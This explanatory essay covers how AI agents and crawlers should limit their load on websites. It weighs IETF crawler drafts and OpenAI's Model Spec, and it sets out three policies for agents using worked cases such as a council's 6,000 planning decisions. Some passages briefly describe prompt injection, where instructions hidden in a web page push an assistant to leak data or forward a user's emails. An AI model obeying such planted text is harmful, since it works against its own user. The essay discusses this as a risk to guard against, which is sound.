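*Crawler best practices* (Illyes, Kuehlewind and Kohn, 2026), whose first author also co-wrote RFC 9309, proposes better manners for high-volume clients. It defines a crawler as an automated client that works "without direct human initiation of individual requests". The words "individual requests" would settle much of the argument over user-triggered fetchers. If an assistant opened 200 pages to answer one question, nobody would have initiated each request individually, so the assistant would be a crawler and would have to obey robots.txt.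 But the definition also describes a crawler as discovering new addresses while it works. A digest of two fixed home pages discovers no new addresses, so its operator could argue that it isn't a crawler.

The draft covers much that RFC 9309 leaves out. A crawler must be able to back off when a server returns errors in the 500s, and preferably also when the server's responses slow down. It should visit at quiet times of day, avoid fetching the same page too often and respect caching headers, which can specify how long a copy stays fresh. It should not try to bypass a login, a CAPTCHA or a paywall without the owner's agreement. If a site has no robots.txt file, the crawler must still respect X-Robots-Tag, a header with instructions about a single page.

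The draft's rules on speed are weaker than they look. It asks crawlers to follow the limits in RFC 9309 where possible, but RFC 9309 has no speed limits. The minimum back-off rule covers only status codes in the 500s, which leaves out 429 ("Too Many Requests"), the code meant for this situation. Backing off only after errors also does little to protect a site from a short burst. In the digest example, a site that fails at 7:01 has already received about 200,000 requests.

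Illyes and colleagues write that the vast majority of large crawlers already follow these practices, but they give no evidence. Their draft lets research crawlers and crawlers under contract with the site exempt themselves if they document a reason. It has no official standing. The latest version, from 21 April 2026, was due to expire on 23 October, and an earlier filing of the same text expired that month too. The IETF agenda for the Web Bot Auth group's July meeting listed the subject for 15 minutes, "as time permits".

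*Best Practices for Responsible Web Data Collection* (Badii, Levy and McKenna, 2026), a competing draft, gives websites less say and crawler operators more detailed advice about load. It says data collectors "MAY exercise discretion" over whether to look for robots.txt at all, and may follow it on some sites but not others. It asks them to record their decisions. Levy and McKenna come from the data-collection side, Levy from the Alliance for Responsible Data Collection and McKenna from Sequentum, which sells web-scraping software.

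The draft lists eight ways to limit requests and recommends that collectors use at least one. Some, such as crawling at "human speed" (for example, a page every five seconds), would do nothing about the breakfast rush. If all 100,000 assistants started at 7:00 and crawled at that speed, the site would receive 20,000 requests a second until they finished 100 seconds later. Random start times, also on the list, would help much more.

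Another method is to stay below some percentage of a site's average daily page loads. If the council's website serves 50,000 pages a day and the assistant's operator sets a ceiling of 1%, the assistant can read 500 decisions a day and finish all 6,000 in 12 days. Unlike a fixed delay, this ceiling adjusts to the site's traffic. But it works only if the operator applies it to all its users together, since 100 assistants at 1% each would double the council's traffic.

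The drafts also disagree about barriers. Badii and colleagues forbid collectors to circumvent a paywall or a restricted login, but let them complete an action that anyone can take to open a page without prior authorisation. That could well include solving a CAPTCHA, which the other draft tells crawlers not to bypass.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Both drafts address the people who run crawlers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, including when they act on a user's behalf. OpenAI added its principles for agents in September 2025 and in October clarified how models should treat text from tools, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes also list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries of those updates mention no change to the rules for agents.

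The part of OpenAI's guidance most relevant to websites covers side effects. Its models should choose actions in proportion to the task and prefer approaches that are "minimally disruptive" to non-users as well as to the user. A website's owner is a non-user, so an assistant that badly slowed a council's site would breach this principle. Most of the examples concern harm to the user, though. They include spending money, deleting files and sending web requests that contain sensitive data, but not the load that ordinary requests put on a website.

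OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, says that models should fill in the details of a task while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". The number of pages to open is usually one of these details. The user with the loft conversion asked for a refusal rate and did not ask the agent to visit 6,000 pages.

The spec also covers instructions that a model finds on a web page, which have no authority by default. OpenAI writes that "a random web page should not be trusted at all". This guards against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page to make an assistant leak data or work against its user.

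This makes it less clear what a model should do with a notice such as "Please don't use automated tools on this page". Under the spec, a model should treat the notice as information rather than a command, but it should also consider the likely preferences of third parties when it interprets a request. The notice is good evidence of what the site's owner prefers, so a model could take it into account.

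One workable rule is that an assistant should defer to a site's owner on access to the site and on little else. An assistant that wrongly trusts a notice asking it to leave deprives its user of a page the user can still open in a browser, but one that wrongly trusts an instruction to forward the user's emails may do permanent damage. The assistant should also disregard a notice telling it never to mention a rival shop's prices, because that concerns what it tells its user, not how it visits the site.

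OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully reflect the spec, which is a statement of intent. Finding out how Dots treats a polite notice requires testing Dots.

### Three ways to fill the gap

When no rule covers its requests, an agent could follow any wishes the site has stated, do what its user asks unless the harm is plain, or act as one would want every such agent to act. The choice makes no difference in the museum case but a large difference in the council case.

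| Visit | Follow the site's stated wishes | Follow the user unless harm is plain | Act as every such agent should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum without a robots.txt file | Open the page | Open the page | Open the page |
| Archive with a file from 2010 | Skip the search and give the user a link | Run the search | Skip the search and give the user a link |
| Tennis club's booking page | No guidance | Check every minute | Check every hour |
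| 6,000 planning decisions | Read them all, at any speed | Read them all, and slow down if the site falters | Look for a download, or read a sample slowly |

Following the site's stated wishes spares the agent from guessing and defers to the owner, who pays for the server and knows what it can handle. Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* argues against giving owners too much control, because automated access helps journalists and watchdogs investigate and helps shoppers compare prices. A company under investigation would have a motive to disallow the investigators. That is a good reason for a newspaper to override a refusal openly and defend the decision, but a poor one for a shopping assistant to do so on its own initiative.

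The bigger weakness is that most of these owners have stated no useful wishes. The tennis club has stated none at all. If the council's robots.txt file allows everything, an agent that checks only that file may request all 6,000 decisions in a minute.

Following the user's wishes lets an agent act when no rule applies. An assistant that refused to visit any site without written permission would be useless, and most owners of public pages want visitors. But an agent can rarely see clearly the harm it contributes to. Checking the tennis page once a minute means 1,440 requests a day, which most servers would hardly notice. If 500 members' assistants did the same, the club would receive 720,000 a day. Members who book for themselves would also lose nearly every cancelled court to somebody's software, and the server's response times wouldn't reveal that harm.

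The third approach catches both problems, and it is particularly relevant to software because copies of one model tend to make similar choices when they receive similar requests. Each choice therefore works more like a policy than like one person's decision to check a page every minute. The agent should consider what would happen if all 500 members had an assistant like it. With hourly checks, the club would receive 12,000 requests a day, or about one every seven seconds. An email alert from the club, if it offers one, would be better still.

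For the council's decisions, this approach leads to Koster's first guideline, to reconsider. The council may publish the data as a single file. If it doesn't, a random sample of 400 decisions would give the refusal rate to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence. At one page every 30 seconds, the sample would take three hours and 20 minutes, while all 6,000 pages would take 50 hours. If the user says they need the exact figure, the assistant can propose the longer job or suggest asking the council.

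The archive is the hardest of the four cases. The owner probably wrote the 2010 rule for search engines, and a single search for one person may do no harm. But the agent can't tell whether the owner had another reason, such as the computing power each search uses. Overriding a written refusal, even an old one, is hard to justify when the agent can give the user a link that takes one click to open.

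The third approach is open to objection because it depends on whose wishes count. A publisher may want no agents at all, while a price-comparison company may want as many as possible. A narrower test avoids some of this disagreement by asking whether the site would still work for its other visitors if every such agent did the same thing. Few people on either side would want the site to stop working. The test doesn't settle whether a publisher should be paid for a summary, but an agent can't settle that in the middle of a task.

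Restraint can also put the user at a disadvantage. An assistant that checks the tennis page every hour will lose cancelled courts to one that checks every ten seconds, and its user may switch to the faster assistant. One company can't prevent this by giving its model better judgement, but the club could by limiting how often each member may load the page or by drawing lots for cancelled courts.

On balance, the third approach is the best of the three for sites that state no rule, as long as agents don't use it to justify ignoring an owner's stated wishes. If a site refuses access, the agent should comply and tell the user what it skipped.

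### What the model can judge and what its operator controls

An agent can't act as every agent should unless someone knows how many agents there are. A model that needs 20 pages for a digest can't detect that 99,999 other assistants need the same pages in the same ten minutes.

A model can still judge a lot during a task. It can decide whether another page would change the answer, reuse a page it has already read, and look for a feed or a download. If its tools report response times, it can slow down when a site does. It can stop at a CAPTCHA. It can also tell the user that a complete answer would take thousands of requests and ask whether a sample would be enough.

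OpenAI's spec already has a place for such limits. It calls for an agreed "scope of autonomy" for each task and suggests recording the permitted tools, constraints on those tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. The constraints could include a ceiling on requests to any one site. The spec also requires every scope to have a shutdown timer. With a 30-day timer, the forgotten digest described earlier would stop after 60 requests unless its user renewed it, instead of making 730 in a year.

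The same limits have to cover sub-agents. If an assistant split the 6,000 decisions among 50 sub-agents, each opening a page every five seconds, each would work at human speed, but together they would send the council ten requests a second and finish in ten minutes. OpenAI requires sub-agents to work within the scope of the original task, so a limit on the whole task would apply to all 50 combined.

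The user's approval is no substitute for the agent's own judgement about its requests. Before a dot pays for something, its user reviews the merchant, the items and the total and then authorises the purchase, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes. Users who can judge whether they want to spend £60 on a sweater still have no way to judge whether the shop's server can handle the search that found it.

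Other decisions belong to the operator alone. It sets the user-agent name, chooses the addresses that requests come from, and decides whether requests are signed, whether users share copies of fetched pages, and when scheduled tasks start. If the operator's browser doesn't identify itself, the model using it stays anonymous however considerately it behaves. A model could pick a random minute for its own digest, but only if it knows that the exact minute doesn't matter to the user. The scheduling software can spread out 100,000 digests far more reliably.

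Operators could also tell websites in advance how much traffic to expect. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a machine-readable card on which an operator that signs its requests publishes its identity, purpose and "rate expectations". A site could compare the card with its logs and complain, or block the operator, if the two didn't match. Publishing an expected rate doesn't by itself limit the operator's traffic, and the comparison works only for requests the operator has signed.

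The surest protection is a limit in the software that fetches pages for all of a company's users. If the operator allows five requests a second to a small site, the fetcher can delay the sixth, whichever assistant sent it and whatever the reason. The assistant then only has to handle a delay, which is much easier than working out how many other users have asked for the same page.
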